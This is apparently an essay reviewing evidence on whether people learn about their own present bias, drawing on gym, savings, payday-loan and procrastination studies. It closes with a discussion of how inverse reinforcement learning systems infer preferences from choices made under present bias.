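Many gym members pay for far more visits than they make. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 first-time members of three New England health clubs from 1997 to 2001. Members on a full-price monthly contract of over $70 went about 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. The clubs also sold passes at $10 a visit, which would have saved money for four out of five of these members. Over a whole membership, they overpaid by an average of about $600 out of $1,400.

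The records contain no forecasts, so DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and asked those who used a health club how often they would go the following month. They forecast 9.5 visits on average, more than twice the 4.17 that the New England members made. When asked to imagine expecting five visits a month, 30 of the 48 preferred passes to a $70 monthly fee. Most people seem willing to pay by the visit if they expect to go rarely, so the members probably chose badly because they expected to go often. But the survey was small and compared one group's forecasts with another group's attendance, so it can't show whether anyone's forecasts improved.

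### Members who stay and members who leave

DellaVigna and Malmendier could follow some members for two years. If low attenders noticed how seldom they went, they should have switched to passes, which would have raised average attendance among the remaining members.

| | Visits per month | Cost per visit | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly contract, months 1–6 | 4.4 | $17 | 866 |
| Monthly contract, months 7–12 | 3.6 | $23 | 577 |
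| Monthly contract, months 13–18 | 3.9 | $21 | 331 |
| Monthly contract, months 19–24 | 4.0 | $21 | 189 |
| Annual contract, year 1 | 4.4 | $15 | 145 |
| Annual contract, year 2 | 6.0 | $11 | 35 |

Annual members who renewed went six times a month in their second year and paid almost the same per visit as they would have with passes. Only about 40% of all annual members, including those with subsidies, were still enrolled in the fifteenth month. The second-year figures could reflect learning, but frequent visitors are more likely to renew, so the average would have risen even if nobody had changed.

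The same can happen to forecasts. Suppose half of a club's members are over-optimistic by 24 percentage points, as in the running example, and the other half forecast correctly. The average misprediction is 12 points. If half of the over-optimistic members leave, the average falls to 8 points, although nobody has learned anything.

Monthly members show the opposite pattern. Those still enrolled in the second year paid more per visit than members did at the start. This too could reflect who left. The clubs did not track visits on passes, so members who realised that passes were cheaper and switched to them dropped out of the data, just like those who gave up exercise. The remaining members would then include a large share who had not learned.

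The monthly contract continues if a member does nothing, while the annual one ends. Even letting an annual membership lapse is therefore ambiguous, because the member may have realised that they rarely go, or may have meant to renew and kept putting it off.

Delays in cancelling are better evidence of a repeated mistake because they show the same person's behaviour over time. Monthly members cancelled on average 2.31 full months after their last visit and paid $187 in the meantime, and one in five waited at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long people would delay if cancelling took about $15 worth of effort and saved $1 a day. Someone with a β of 0.8 who knew their own β would delay about five days, while a naive person with a β of 0.7 would delay over sixty, because each day they would expect to cancel the next day.

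If this explanation is right, the average member made the same wrong prediction about sixty times in a row. Someone who learned as Ali's Planner does would have stopped much sooner. But nobody asked the members whether they intended to cancel, and some may have forgotten that they were still paying. Forgetting doesn't explain why members overpaid from the start, though. Members who had paid more per visit also tended to take longer to cancel, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.19.

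### Forecasts by new and established members

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, compared gym members' forecasts of their own attendance with how often they later went. The 1,248 participants had all belonged to a university-run gym in the American Midwest for at least eight weeks. On average, participants forecast 11.5 visits over the next four weeks, but those who were not paid to go made 7.2.

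These members had averaged 6.9 visits in the previous four weeks, so predicting that the next month would match the last would have been almost exactly right on average. The researchers also asked for forecasts at various rates of pay, and the error hardly changed. At $7 per visit, participants forecast 17.7 visits and made 13.3.

Beginners are worse at predicting how often they will exercise. According to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, 836 new gym members predicted three visits a week. They went twice in the first week and about once a week after eight weeks. Acland and Levy, in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited Berkeley students and staff who did not exercise regularly, and asked the same 111 people for forecasts twice, a month apart.

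| | Who made the forecasts | Forecasts per person | Forecast divided by actual visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Malmendier | People in a mall, compared with members elsewhere | 1 | 2.3 |
| Quartz | 836 new members | 1 | 1.5 in the first week, 3 after eight weeks |
| Carrera and colleagues | 1,248 established members | 1 | 1.6 |
| Acland and Levy | 111 people who rarely exercised | 2 | 2.5–5.5, then 2–4 |

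Comparing these studies does not show whether forecasts improve with gym experience, because they sampled different people. Acland and Levy chose people who seldom exercised, whereas Carrera and colleagues studied people who had kept a membership and used it. Regular gym-goers may have been better at forecasting before they joined. Selection could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction if members who realised how rarely they went had already cancelled, leaving the more optimistic ones behind.

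People asked how often they will go to the gym may instead say how often they would like to go, and that answer might not change even as they learn more about themselves. To separate forecasts from wishes, Carrera and colleagues asked for a goal and a best guess separately. In addition to asking for a direct forecast, Acland and Levy asked people how much money they would accept instead of a coupon that paid them for each visit in a particular week. A coupon paying $1 a visit should be worth about $3 to someone who expects to go three times. Before the month began, participants valued it at $3.44 on average and directly forecast about 3.3 visits.

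The two answers agree, which suggests that people believed their forecasts. The test is not very strict, because the researchers paid out on only one choice by one randomly selected person at a time. But the New England members also acted on high expectations when they paid $70 a month of their own money.

### Showing people their own attendance

Carrera and colleagues also tested whether reminding people of their past attendance makes their forecasts more accurate. In the first of three rounds, about half of the 350 participants were shown, before making a forecast, a graph of their weekly gym visits over the past twenty weeks. The graph made no difference to their forecasts or their attendance.

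These gym members still overestimated their attendance with the record in front of them, so forgetting the days they skipped is unlikely to be the main reason they were too optimistic. They seem to have expected the coming month to be different. The gym graph showed only visits, whereas the summary that helped in the experiment by Breig and colleagues covered delays and wrong predictions. A member who sees that they went seven times may not remember expecting to go eleven.

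In the second and third rounds, Carrera and colleagues asked people to estimate their average weekly visits while looking at the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This time people lowered their forecasts. The researchers estimate that people's actual β was 0.55 on average, while the β they believed they had (β̂) was 0.86 without the information and 0.78 with it. With the information, people understood about half of their present bias, up from about 30%.

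Participants could have lowered their forecasts without learning anything about self-control, just by subtracting a visit a week. To check this, the researchers asked people how much they would pay for incentives to go to the gym, a method economists have since extended to payday borrowers. To someone with no present bias, an extra dollar per visit is worth roughly a dollar for each visit they expect to make. Someone who wants to go more often than they expect to will pay more than that, because the incentive will also help them go. Without the information, people would pay an average of $0.66 above their expected earnings for each extra dollar per visit. The information raised this amount by $1.36, so people seem to have become more aware that they needed help.

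It is unclear whether the participants learned this from their own record or from hearing about other people's mistakes. The graph alone had no effect, which suggests the second explanation, but the researchers changed two things at once. Carrera and colleagues may have prompted their participants to apply to themselves what they knew about other people, which Fedyk's participants had failed to do. That would be a useful way to correct beliefs, but it wouldn't be learning from one's own experience.

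### A month between forecasts

Acland and Levy come closest to observing learning about exercise directly, because they asked the same people twice to predict their gym visits in the same future weeks. During the month between the two predictions, they paid about half of the participants $100 if they went to the gym twice a week. The others received only $25 for a single visit before that month.

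Averaged over weeks with and without coupons, participants lowered their forecasts by 0.72 visits a week. The new forecasts were more accurate but still two to four times too high. In Ali's exercise example, an over-optimistic Planner takes about two weeks on average to change course, so these participants learned more slowly than his example would imply.

The participants also may not have learned about self-control. Acland and Levy found a similar fall when they compared forecasts made equally far in advance, so the fall was probably not just because the second forecast was made closer to the weeks in question. They suggest that people were too hopeful about their free time at the start of the semester and became more realistic after a few weeks of classes. If so, the same people could be just as optimistic at the start of the next semester, but there was no third forecast to check this.

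The participants' earlier experience is also hard to interpret. Almost half had not visited the campus gym in the 37 weeks before the experiment. They may have meant to go and learned little from repeatedly failing to, or they may never have meant to go, in which case they could not have learned from those weeks how well they keep to a plan.

Over the eight weeks after the payments ended, the paid group made about 0.19 more gym visits a week than the unpaid group. This roughly doubled average attendance, though the difference was no longer significant after the winter break. Participants did not foresee the change. For weeks without a coupon, the unpaid group lowered its forecasts by 0.42 visits, while the paid group's forecasts hardly moved, apparently because its members were by then going more often. Acland and Levy interpret this as a habit that people failed to predict, but they accept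 that participants may instead have discovered that they liked the gym or made friends there.

A habit can narrow the gap between forecasts and behaviour without improving self-knowledge. Suppose a month of regular visits reduces the effort of every visit in the running example by 0.1, which raises attendance from 48% to 58%. If the person still forecasts 72%, the gap shrinks from 24 points to 14, although β̂ is still 0.9. Once they notice that going has become easier, they raise the forecast to 82%, and the gap returns to 24 points.

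In an earlier version of their paper, Acland and Levy estimated a level of naivety consistent with a β of 0.7 and a β̂ of 0.9, meaning that participants understood about a third of their present bias. This is close to the 30% for the established gym members who saw no information, even though those members had much more recent experience of exercising. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the comparison provides no evidence that regular exercise teaches people about their present bias.

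### Choosing commitments and breaking them

Carrera and colleagues found reasons to doubt that greater demand for commitment shows that people have learned about their present bias. They offered participants a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. About half (49%) chose the conditional payment, which someone without present bias would have no reason to do. But between 27% and 34% chose contracts that paid only if they went *less* often than a set number of times. About half of the people who wanted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer.

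No one needs both contracts to control themselves, so some participants must have misjudged what the contracts were worth or just liked accepting offers. The information that made people more aware of their present bias also reduced demand for contracts that required more visits. People who learn about their present bias may want less commitment of this kind because they now expect to miss the target and lose the $80.

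John (*When Commitment Fails*, 2018) studied people who chose their own commitments and then broke them. She worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people from low-income areas. Half could open a savings account that required regular deposits towards a goal, with a penalty for default that they set themselves. Of those offered the account, 27% opened one, and 55% of these defaulted. Those who defaulted lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

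These savers had in effect predicted that they would keep up the deposits, and most were wrong. John doubts that bad luck was the main cause, because unexpected expenses would have stopped people at all stages of their plans, but most savers either gave up right after opening the account or finished. She suggests that many chose penalties too small to overcome their present bias. People who seemed more aware of their bias were less likely to open the account, but when they did open one, they set higher penalties and defaulted less.

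John later offered these clients the account again for a second round. She concludes from their responses that a significant share had opened the first account by mistake. This suggests that they learned something from failing, but not necessarily about β. They may have decided that their income was too irregular for fixed deposits, or that they would never manage to save. The second conclusion would put them in the position of Christensen's pessimist.

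Savers in other studies often fail as well. In one that John reviews, only 6 of the 62 people who set themselves a target amount reached it within a year. She names the data-entry workers studied by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) as an exception. They set themselves cautious targets, faced large penalties for missing them, and could choose these contracts repeatedly. According to Carrera and colleagues, workers who showed signs of present bias were more likely to choose the contracts, but only after repeated exposure to them. Their first choices seem to have been partly mistakes.

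This is the best field evidence that experience leads people to the commitments they need. It concerns who chose the contracts, not whether more workers chose them over time. The workers may also have learned more about the contracts than about themselves. Someone who always knew they slacked off might still need several tries to find out that a penalty helped. Asking workers early on and again later to forecast their output without a contract would help separate these explanations.

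### Deadlines and phones

People can also behave better on repeated tasks without getting better at predicting their own behavior. For *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) paid New York University students to alphabetize long lists of words. Some had a week to sort one list for $20, and others had two weeks to sort three lists for $15 each. Bisin and Hyndman classed students as present-biased if they described themselves as less conscientious. These students procrastinated when they had one list, but with three lists they behaved much like everyone else.

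Bisin and Hyndman think that repeated tasks led students to use their own methods of self-control, such as planning ahead or setting private deadlines, much like Bénabou and Tirole's personal rules. The experiment does not show learning over time, because it compared different students, some with one list and others with three. The three-list group could also earn more than twice as much in total, which gave them more reason to get organised.

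Judging these students by the lists they finished would overstate their self-awareness. When Bisin and Hyndman let students set binding deadlines for themselves, many present-biased students with three lists did so, although similar students had managed without them. Those who set deadlines seem to have underestimated their self-control, which is the opposite of the usual error. Students also overestimated their chances of finishing, and especially of carrying on after a failed attempt. Deadlines did not increase the number of tasks completed.

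People get far more practice with phone use than with word lists or savings plans. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song repeatedly asked the same people to forecast their smartphone use. Participants tended to underestimate it, though by much less than gym members overestimate their visits. The researchers concluded that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how today's use builds a habit. The small errors are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because people whose use is steady can forecast it well by repeating last week's figure.

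## Whether better predictions mean that people know their bias

Payday borrowers get frequent and expensive evidence about their own behaviour. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States, a typical one costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391% a year. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) worked with a large lender at which 80% of loans were followed by another within eight weeks. They asked customers how likely they were to borrow again, then checked state records to see who did.

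### Borrowers who forecast well

The experiment ran in 41 of the lender's shops in Indiana from January to March 2019. Of the 13,191 people who borrowed there on survey days, 2,122 completed a survey on a tablet, and 1,205 of those respondents met criteria that the researchers fixed beforehand, such as passing an attention check. Their average loan was $373, about the same as for the lender's other customers.

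Participants stated the probability, in steps of 10%, that they would take out another payday loan from any lender in the next eight weeks. The researchers did not pay for accuracy, because borrowers could have used a paid forecast to commit themselves to staying out of debt.

On average, participants forecast a 70% chance that they would borrow again. Among those randomly assigned to receive no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did. Most of the error came from people who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months. They made up about a quarter of the sample and underestimated their borrowing by 20 percentage points. The other three quarters were right on average, mostly because they gave higher forecasts, not because they borrowed less.

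Experts had expected borrowers' predictions to be much less accurate. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 experts, two thirds of them university economists and the rest mainly regulators, congressional staff and policy researchers. After hearing that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again, the experts guessed on average that borrowers would forecast only 40%.

### What borrowers would pay to stay out of debt

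A person can know they will probably borrow again without wanting to borrow less. To measure how much people wanted to borrow less, Allcott and colleagues described a $100 reward for taking no payday loan in the next eight weeks. With the reward on offer, participants' average forecast of their chance of borrowing fell from 70% to 50%. They then chose between the reward and various guaranteed sums of money.

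The reward is equivalent to giving borrowers $100 and raising the price of borrowing again by $100. A borrower who has no present bias and doesn't mind risk would still borrow half the time and lose the whole $100. In the 20% of cases where the reward changes their mind, not borrowing means giving up something worth between nothing and $100 to them, or $50 on average. Their expected loss is therefore $50 + $10 = $60, so the reward is worth $40 to them.

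Participants valued it at $52 on average. The extra $12 is what they would pay to have the reward influence their later decisions, and it reveals β̂. The average loan came to about $427 with the fee. Someone who expects to give that debt too little weight when the time comes gains (1 − β̂) times its size whenever the reward stops them from borrowing. Adding half of the reward to the debt, because borrowing again also forfeits the reward, gives

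12 = (1 − β̂) × 477 × 0.20,

so β̂ is about 0.87.

We can then calculate β from the forecasts. Participants expected $100 to change their borrowing by 20 points, so their 4-point error is equivalent to about $20. When payday came, they gave a $427 debt only as much weight as they had expected to give a $407 debt. The ratio of β to β̂ is therefore 407 ÷ 427, or 0.95, which puts β at about 0.83. Allcott and colleagues report the same two numbers for borrowers who don't mind risk.

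However, these borrowers were risk-averse, valuing a coin flip for $100 at only $42. A risk-averse borrower with no present bias would value the uncertain reward at less than $40, so more of the $52 must reflect a wish to borrow less. If the coin-flip answers measure risk aversion correctly, β̂ falls to 0.76 and β to 0.74. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the answers overstate risk aversion, and they treat the two sets of estimates as bounds.

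Both sets assume that participants believed what they said about the reward. If they privately expected it to cut their borrowing by 10 points instead of 20, the risk-neutral calculation would give a β̂ of about 0.64 and a β of about 0.58.

### Two readings of one table

Heidhues and colleagues argue that experienced borrowers overestimate how pressing their expenses are. If so, the measured β should rise to β̂ with experience, whereas β̂ should fall to β if borrowers learn their true bias.

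The quoted estimates are for risk-neutral borrowers and match those in the payday study. The lower half of the table gives the estimates that use the coin-flip answers.

| | Estimated β | Estimated β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, 0–3 recent loans | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Risk-neutral, 4 or more | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cautious, 0–3 recent loans | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Cautious, 4 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the risk-neutral figures, the gap between β and β̂ is 0.19 for beginners and zero for the experienced. β is 0.13 higher for the experienced, and β̂ is 0.06 lower. This is closer to misattribution than to correct learning, as Heidhues and colleagues say, although they do not predict the fall in β̂, which makes up about a third of the change.

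If borrowers are assumed to be risk-averse, the proportions are similar but the changes are tiny. β rises by 0.05, β̂ falls by 0.03, and the margin of error for the beginners' β runs from 0.52 to 0.75. These figures are nearly compatible with β̂ simply falling to a true β of about 0.75. The case for misattribution therefore depends on assuming that borrowers are risk-neutral. Heidhues and colleagues chose the risk-neutral estimates to match the borrower in their model, but Allcott and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic.

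The amount borrowers would pay for the reward is also evidence against pure misattribution. For each additional loan they had taken in the previous six months, they would pay about $1.09 more for help with borrowing less. If β̂ never changed, experience would not affect this amount. The increase per loan was about three times as large for loans from earlier spells of borrowing as for loans from the current one. People who got out of debt and then borrowed again may have learned something that people in their first long spell have not.

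Allcott and colleagues surveyed each borrower once, so all of these comparisons are between different people. Controlling for income, credit score and the size and length of the loan hardly changed the relationship between experience and accuracy, but the groups could still have differed in other ways. People who learned their bias should borrow somewhat less, while people who came to exaggerate their needs should borrow more, and only repeated observation could check this. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, a fully naive borrower with a β of 0.74 borrows again 85% of the time, and a sophisticated one 76% of the time.

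The choice between the readings matters for policy. Allcott and colleagues conclude that banning payday loans would harm borrowers, because in their main simulations people with the estimated biases still get 89–96% of the benefit that someone without present bias would. If experienced borrowers misjudge their own bias, they overvalue the money they borrow and undervalue paying it back early, and the benefit is smaller than in those simulations.

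### Learning about repayment, or about work

Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for the beginners' lower β. One is that everyone has the same β and that experience taught people how hard it is to repay. A beginner who expected repayment to be 79% as painful as it turned out to be would make the same forecasts as one whose β is 79% of their β̂. If this explanation is right, the beginners' true β would be about 0.92, close to the experienced borrowers' 0.86, and neither group would ever have been naive about its bias.

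The other possibility is that the groups really differ. Borrowers with an especially low β may notice that payday loans leave them worse off and stop using them without working out why, which fits Laibson's idea that people can drift towards better choices because of how earlier ones turned out. The remaining borrowers would then have a higher β, although nobody's view of themselves had changed. Selection could also work the other way. Sophisticated people borrow again less often, so frequent borrowers should include a larger share of naive people, and comparing the groups would understate how much people learn from experience.

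The same doubt applies to the Munich participants in *Learning about One's Self*, whose forecasts improved after a single session of work. According to Heidhues and colleagues, the experiment gives strong evidence that people learned how unpleasant the work was, but weaker evidence that they learned about their present bias. The participants could have been right about their bias all along, or they could have stayed naive about it and come to exaggerate how unpleasant the work was.

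Comparing forecasts with plans helps separate learning about β from learning about effort. In the running example, the person's forecast divided by their plan is 0.9, their β̂, and it stays at 0.9 if they come to believe that exercise is 50% harder. Beliefs about effort, whether mistaken or corrected, move plans and forecasts together, while learning about β lowers only the forecast.

In Munich, the average forecast divided by the share of participants who committed to high effort was 0.91 before the first session and 0.92 before the second. These ratios are not estimates of β̂, because costs in a real task are not evenly spread as they are in the gym example. But the effort participants wanted to make and the effort they expected to make fell by about the same proportion, as they would if participants were learning about the work. The ratio of actual to planned effort was 0.76 and then 0.75,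 whereas it would have risen towards the forecast ratio if participants had misattributed their behaviour. One session may be too few for either ratio to change.

### Judging other people

People may also know about present bias without applying that knowledge to themselves. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 accounting students at the University of San Francisco on the first day of a course. They had until 2 April to choose a company to study and email its accounts to the instructor. No two students could choose the same company. Each student predicted when they would send the email, when their classmates would, or both.

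On average, students expected to send their own email 22 days before the deadline and thought their classmates would send theirs 9 days before it. The real average was 7 days, and about a quarter of the students missed the deadline. If students had predicted the same date for themselves as for their classmates, their average prediction would have been off by 2 days instead of 15. Of the students who made both predictions, 58% expected to be earlier than their classmates and 12% expected to be later.

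Students could have predicted their classmates' lateness without knowing its cause, just as gym-goers can predict their attendance by counting past visits. Fedyk's laboratory experiment measures beliefs about present bias more directly. Participants chose how many rounds of a dull task to do, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later date. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate. Those who predicted their own choices foresaw almost none of this difference, while those who predicted other people's choices expected a difference of about 1.4 rounds. Participants therefore had a general idea that people find work harder to face on the day, but they barely applied it to themselves.

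In the published article, Fedyk (2025) estimates β at 0.82. Participants acted as if β were 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves, so they expected to do slightly more on the day than they had planned. Those who were most optimistic about their own self-control relative to other people's also tended to think that they would enjoy the task more, or have more free time, than others would. Optimism about self-control may therefore be part of a broader optimism about one's own prospects. If so, what people learn about their circumstances might not last any longer than what they learn about β.

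### Why adults still misjudge unfamiliar tasks

Heidhues and colleagues use results like these to argue that people can make better predictions without learning about their present bias. In a few settings, people's forecasts seem to improve within days or months. Adults have been in many such settings, so if they learned about their present bias each time, they should start a new task with a fair idea of it. This would largely hold even if β varied across activities, because people would still learn their average. Yet in most experiments with unfamiliar tasks, participants are quite naive. They argue that misattribution explains both facts, because people form beliefs about gaming or payday loans that improve their forecasts there but don't help them elsewhere.

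Allcott and colleagues think that learning depends on the setting. Payday loans involve substantial sums, clear feedback and a new decision every few weeks. A single laboratory task has low stakes and no repetition, and going to the gym is repeated but involves little money. These differences explain why payday borrowers might learn more than other people, but they explain less well why a borrower who has learned that they put things off would not apply that lesson at the gym.

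The simplest explanation is that borrowers did not learn about their bias and just expected to keep behaving as they had. People who forecast this way will predict well only where they have a record of their past behavior. This fits most of the evidence without the false beliefs that misattribution requires. It doesn't explain why more experienced borrowers would pay more for help, unless they also notice that they keep doing something they would rather not do.

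Fedyk's results weaken the argument from transfer in one respect, because the argument assumes that people who understood present bias would expect it in themselves. Her participants understood it in others but did not expect it in themselves, so adults could learn a good deal about present bias and still be too optimistic at the start of each new task. The results support the premise of Heidhues and colleagues that a flattering self-view can survive evidence, but they do not show whether people invent other causes for their behaviour.

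Some of the evidence suggests that learning carries over. The Munich participants learned about as well when they switched to a different task, though the new task was similar.

### Changing something after forecasts have become accurate

People who know their present bias (β) and people who misunderstand themselves make the same forecasts as long as the incentive and setting stay the same. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher has to wait until forecasts are accurate and then change the incentive or the setting.

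Suppose the person in the running example correctly forecasts, after a year, that they will go to the gym on 48% of days. They may have learned that their β is 0.6, or they may still believe it is 0.9 and think exercise takes 50% more effort than it really does. The table shows what they would forecast under each set of beliefs after three different changes.

| Change | What the person does | Forecast if they learned β | Forecast if they blamed the effort |
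|---|---|---|---|
| A later reward worth 0.1 per visit | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| A shorter journey, saving 0.1 in effort per visit | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| A new activity with the same costs and benefits | 48% | 48% | 72% |

Changing the later reward doesn't expose the mistake in this case, because the person who blamed the effort overrates both the effort and the weight they will give to the reward by half, and the two errors cancel. A shorter journey exposes the errors because it affects only the effort. In the gaming example, the person instead overestimated how much they enjoy games, and a change in later harm was enough to expose the error. Since a researcher doesn't know in advance which false explanation a person has adopted, a good test would vary both the present and the later payoffs.

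Correctly predicting the effect of an incentive does not prove that people know their bias. The gym members studied by Carrera and colleagues predicted the effect of a $7 payment almost exactly, but they overestimated their attendance both with and without it.

The payday study comes close to the test, because its $100 reward was new to borrowers whose ordinary forecasts were already accurate. Participants expected the reward to cut their borrowing by 20 percentage points, from 70% to 50%, but it cut borrowing by about 4 points, from 74% to 70%. Experienced borrowers were no better than beginners at predicting their borrowing with the reward on offer. Heidhues and colleagues see the overestimate of the reward's effect as support for their model, which predicts it.

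However, the error is much too large for misattribution to be the main cause. With the beginners' β of 0.73 and β̂ of 0.92, the simplest version of the model implies that people would expect a response about 1.26 times the real one, or about 5 points where the real response was 4. Participants expected 20. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers forgot about the reward, or did not realise how much their need for money varies. Participants who earned the $100 claimed only 44% of the gift cards, compared with 76% of the $10 cards that everyone received the day after the survey. People who knew their β exactly would make the same error if they forgot an unfamiliar reward.

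A change that borrowers could not forget would make a cleaner test. A lender could announce a higher fee for the next two months and ask the same customers, before and after the announcement, how often they expected to borrow. Customers who knew their β would forecast the drop correctly, unless they misjudged how much their need for money varies. To check for that mistake, the lender could also collect a small part of the existing fee when customers took out the loan instead of two weeks later. Present bias makes people respond more strongly to a cost they pay immediately. Customers who still thought their bias was mild would expect the earlier payment to make little difference, and would then borrow less than they had forecast.

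## When a system that infers preferences can treat self-awareness as fixed

A researcher can raise a lender's fee and ask customers how they expect to respond. A value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour, often has only a record of past choices, such as a gym's attendance log. To interpret these choices, it must assume something about β̂, and the simplest assumption is that β̂ never changes. Even if false, this assumption does no harm for some choices, but it produces large errors for others.

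### Working back from choices to wants

The main technique for inferring preferences from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns rewards to outcomes and a computer learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, partly because it is often easier to show a machine how to do a task than to write down a suitable reward. Economists had already developed a similar method, dynamic discrete choice, which they use to predict how people would respond to new taxes or regulations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields use almost the same mathematics. The largest application they know of used 110 million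 Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery.

Both methods need a rule that connects what people want to what they choose. The usual one, called softmax, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(αV). V is what the option is worth to the person, including what it leads to later, and α measures how consistently they choose. If α is 1 and two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. Economists attribute the other 27% to factors the person can see and the observer can't. In the running example, the daily burden of exercise is one such factor, because the person knows it each morning but the log shows only whether they went.

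Standard systems for inferring preferences assume that people plan well and discount the future at a constant rate, so they can't represent someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Such a system would infer that the person wants to smoke.

### A model that allows for temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) changed the rule to allow for such people. In its main example, someone walks through a neighbourhood to find a place to eat, and the direct route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts.

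Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival, and the café is worth 4 on arrival and 19 one step later. One doughnut shop is four steps from the start. The café is seven steps away by the direct route, which passes a second doughnut shop after five steps. A nine-step route avoids that shop.

| | Value at the start | Value one step from the second shop |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 2.0 | |
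| Second doughnut shop | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Café, direct route | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Café, longer route | 2.1 | |

A naive person sets off for the café by the direct route and ends up in the second doughnut shop. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the longer route. In the model, the two types differ only in how they predict their own later choices. When predicting a later choice, a naive person counts delays from today, while a sophisticated person counts them from the time of that choice, as they will when they get there. This corresponds to a β̂ of 1 for the naive person and a β̂ equal to β for the sophisticated one.

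To infer what someone wants, the system considers a large set of possible people. Each has particular rewards for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, values of k and α, and a type, which can be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The system calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule, starting from equal probabilities. If someone heads for the café and ends up with doughnuts, either their choices are very erratic or they are naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

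In another example, the same person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the longer route on the day they choose the café. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts, while the model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Of the 50 people Evans and colleagues asked, 27 (54%) chose the café, a narrow majority. This comparison tests whether the model reasons as observers do rather than whether it is right about the walker. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

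The model holds a person's type constant because each hypothesis about the person has to explain the whole record, including all three meals. It also has no partially naive type. The people in it update their beliefs about which restaurants are open, but never about themselves. Suppose a walker gives in to the doughnuts one Monday and takes the longer route the next. A friend might guess that the walker had learned their lesson, but the model has to settle on one type and explain the other walk by noise or something else, such as a mistaken belief that a restaurant was open.

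More recent work has mostly relaxed other assumptions about how people plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people pay attention to, using simulated behaviour in real driving scenarios. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for situations where a person's actions reveal most about their planning limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets how far people look ahead vary with the situation, which raised the share of actions the system predicted correctly from 55% to 65% in a simulated road crossing and from 63% to 72% in a driving game. But the rule linking the situation to foresight stays the same throughout the data, and the system does not model present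 bias.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out which options reward them. They point out that earlier work on people's mistakes, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that the way a person acts is fixed over time.

### Which choices depend on β̂

The best argument for treating β̂ as constant is that many choices don't depend on it. In the running example, the person decides whether to exercise today by comparing the day's cost with 0.48, whatever their β̂. If β̂ fell from 0.9 to 0.7 over a year, the person would still exercise on 48% of days, and a system would draw the same conclusions from the log no matter which β̂ it assumed.

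In the model in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025), an option is worth its immediate payoff plus βδ times the value of what the person expects to follow, which depends on how they think they will behave later. Choices depend only on differences between options, so if two options lead to the same future choices with the same payoffs, the expected future value cancels out. Abbring and colleagues assume that people are sophisticated, but the cancellation holds whatever people believe about their own future behavior. β̂ therefore matters only when today's choice affects which choices the person will face later or the payoffs from those choices.

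Joining a gym, signing a contract and putting off a job all have this effect. Suppose a club charges a fee of 0.30 a day, payable later, and the person has no other way to exercise. They join if they expect to gain more than 0.30 a day from going when they feel like it. They compare the same expected gain with 0.30 when deciding whether to sign the contract that obliges them to exercise every day, so both decisions change at the same β̂. The last row of the table describes a one-off job that costs 1 on the day and brings 0.1 every day afterwards.

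| Choice | If β̂ is 0.9 | If β̂ is 0.7 | Choice changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise today | On 48% of days | On 48% of days | Never |
| Sign the daily contract | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| Join the club | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| Do the one-off job | Never | Never | About 0.62 |

The job shows that a choice may not change even when β̂ changes a lot, although the choice depends on β̂. With a β of 0.6, waiting saves the person 0.4 in today's terms and loses them 0.06 for each day of delay, so they will accept a delay of up to six days. If β̂ is 0.7, they expect their future selves to accept only four days, so they expect to finish the job within five. They therefore wait, and they make the same choice every day. They act now only if β̂ is so close to β that they expect waiting to delay the job by more than six days.

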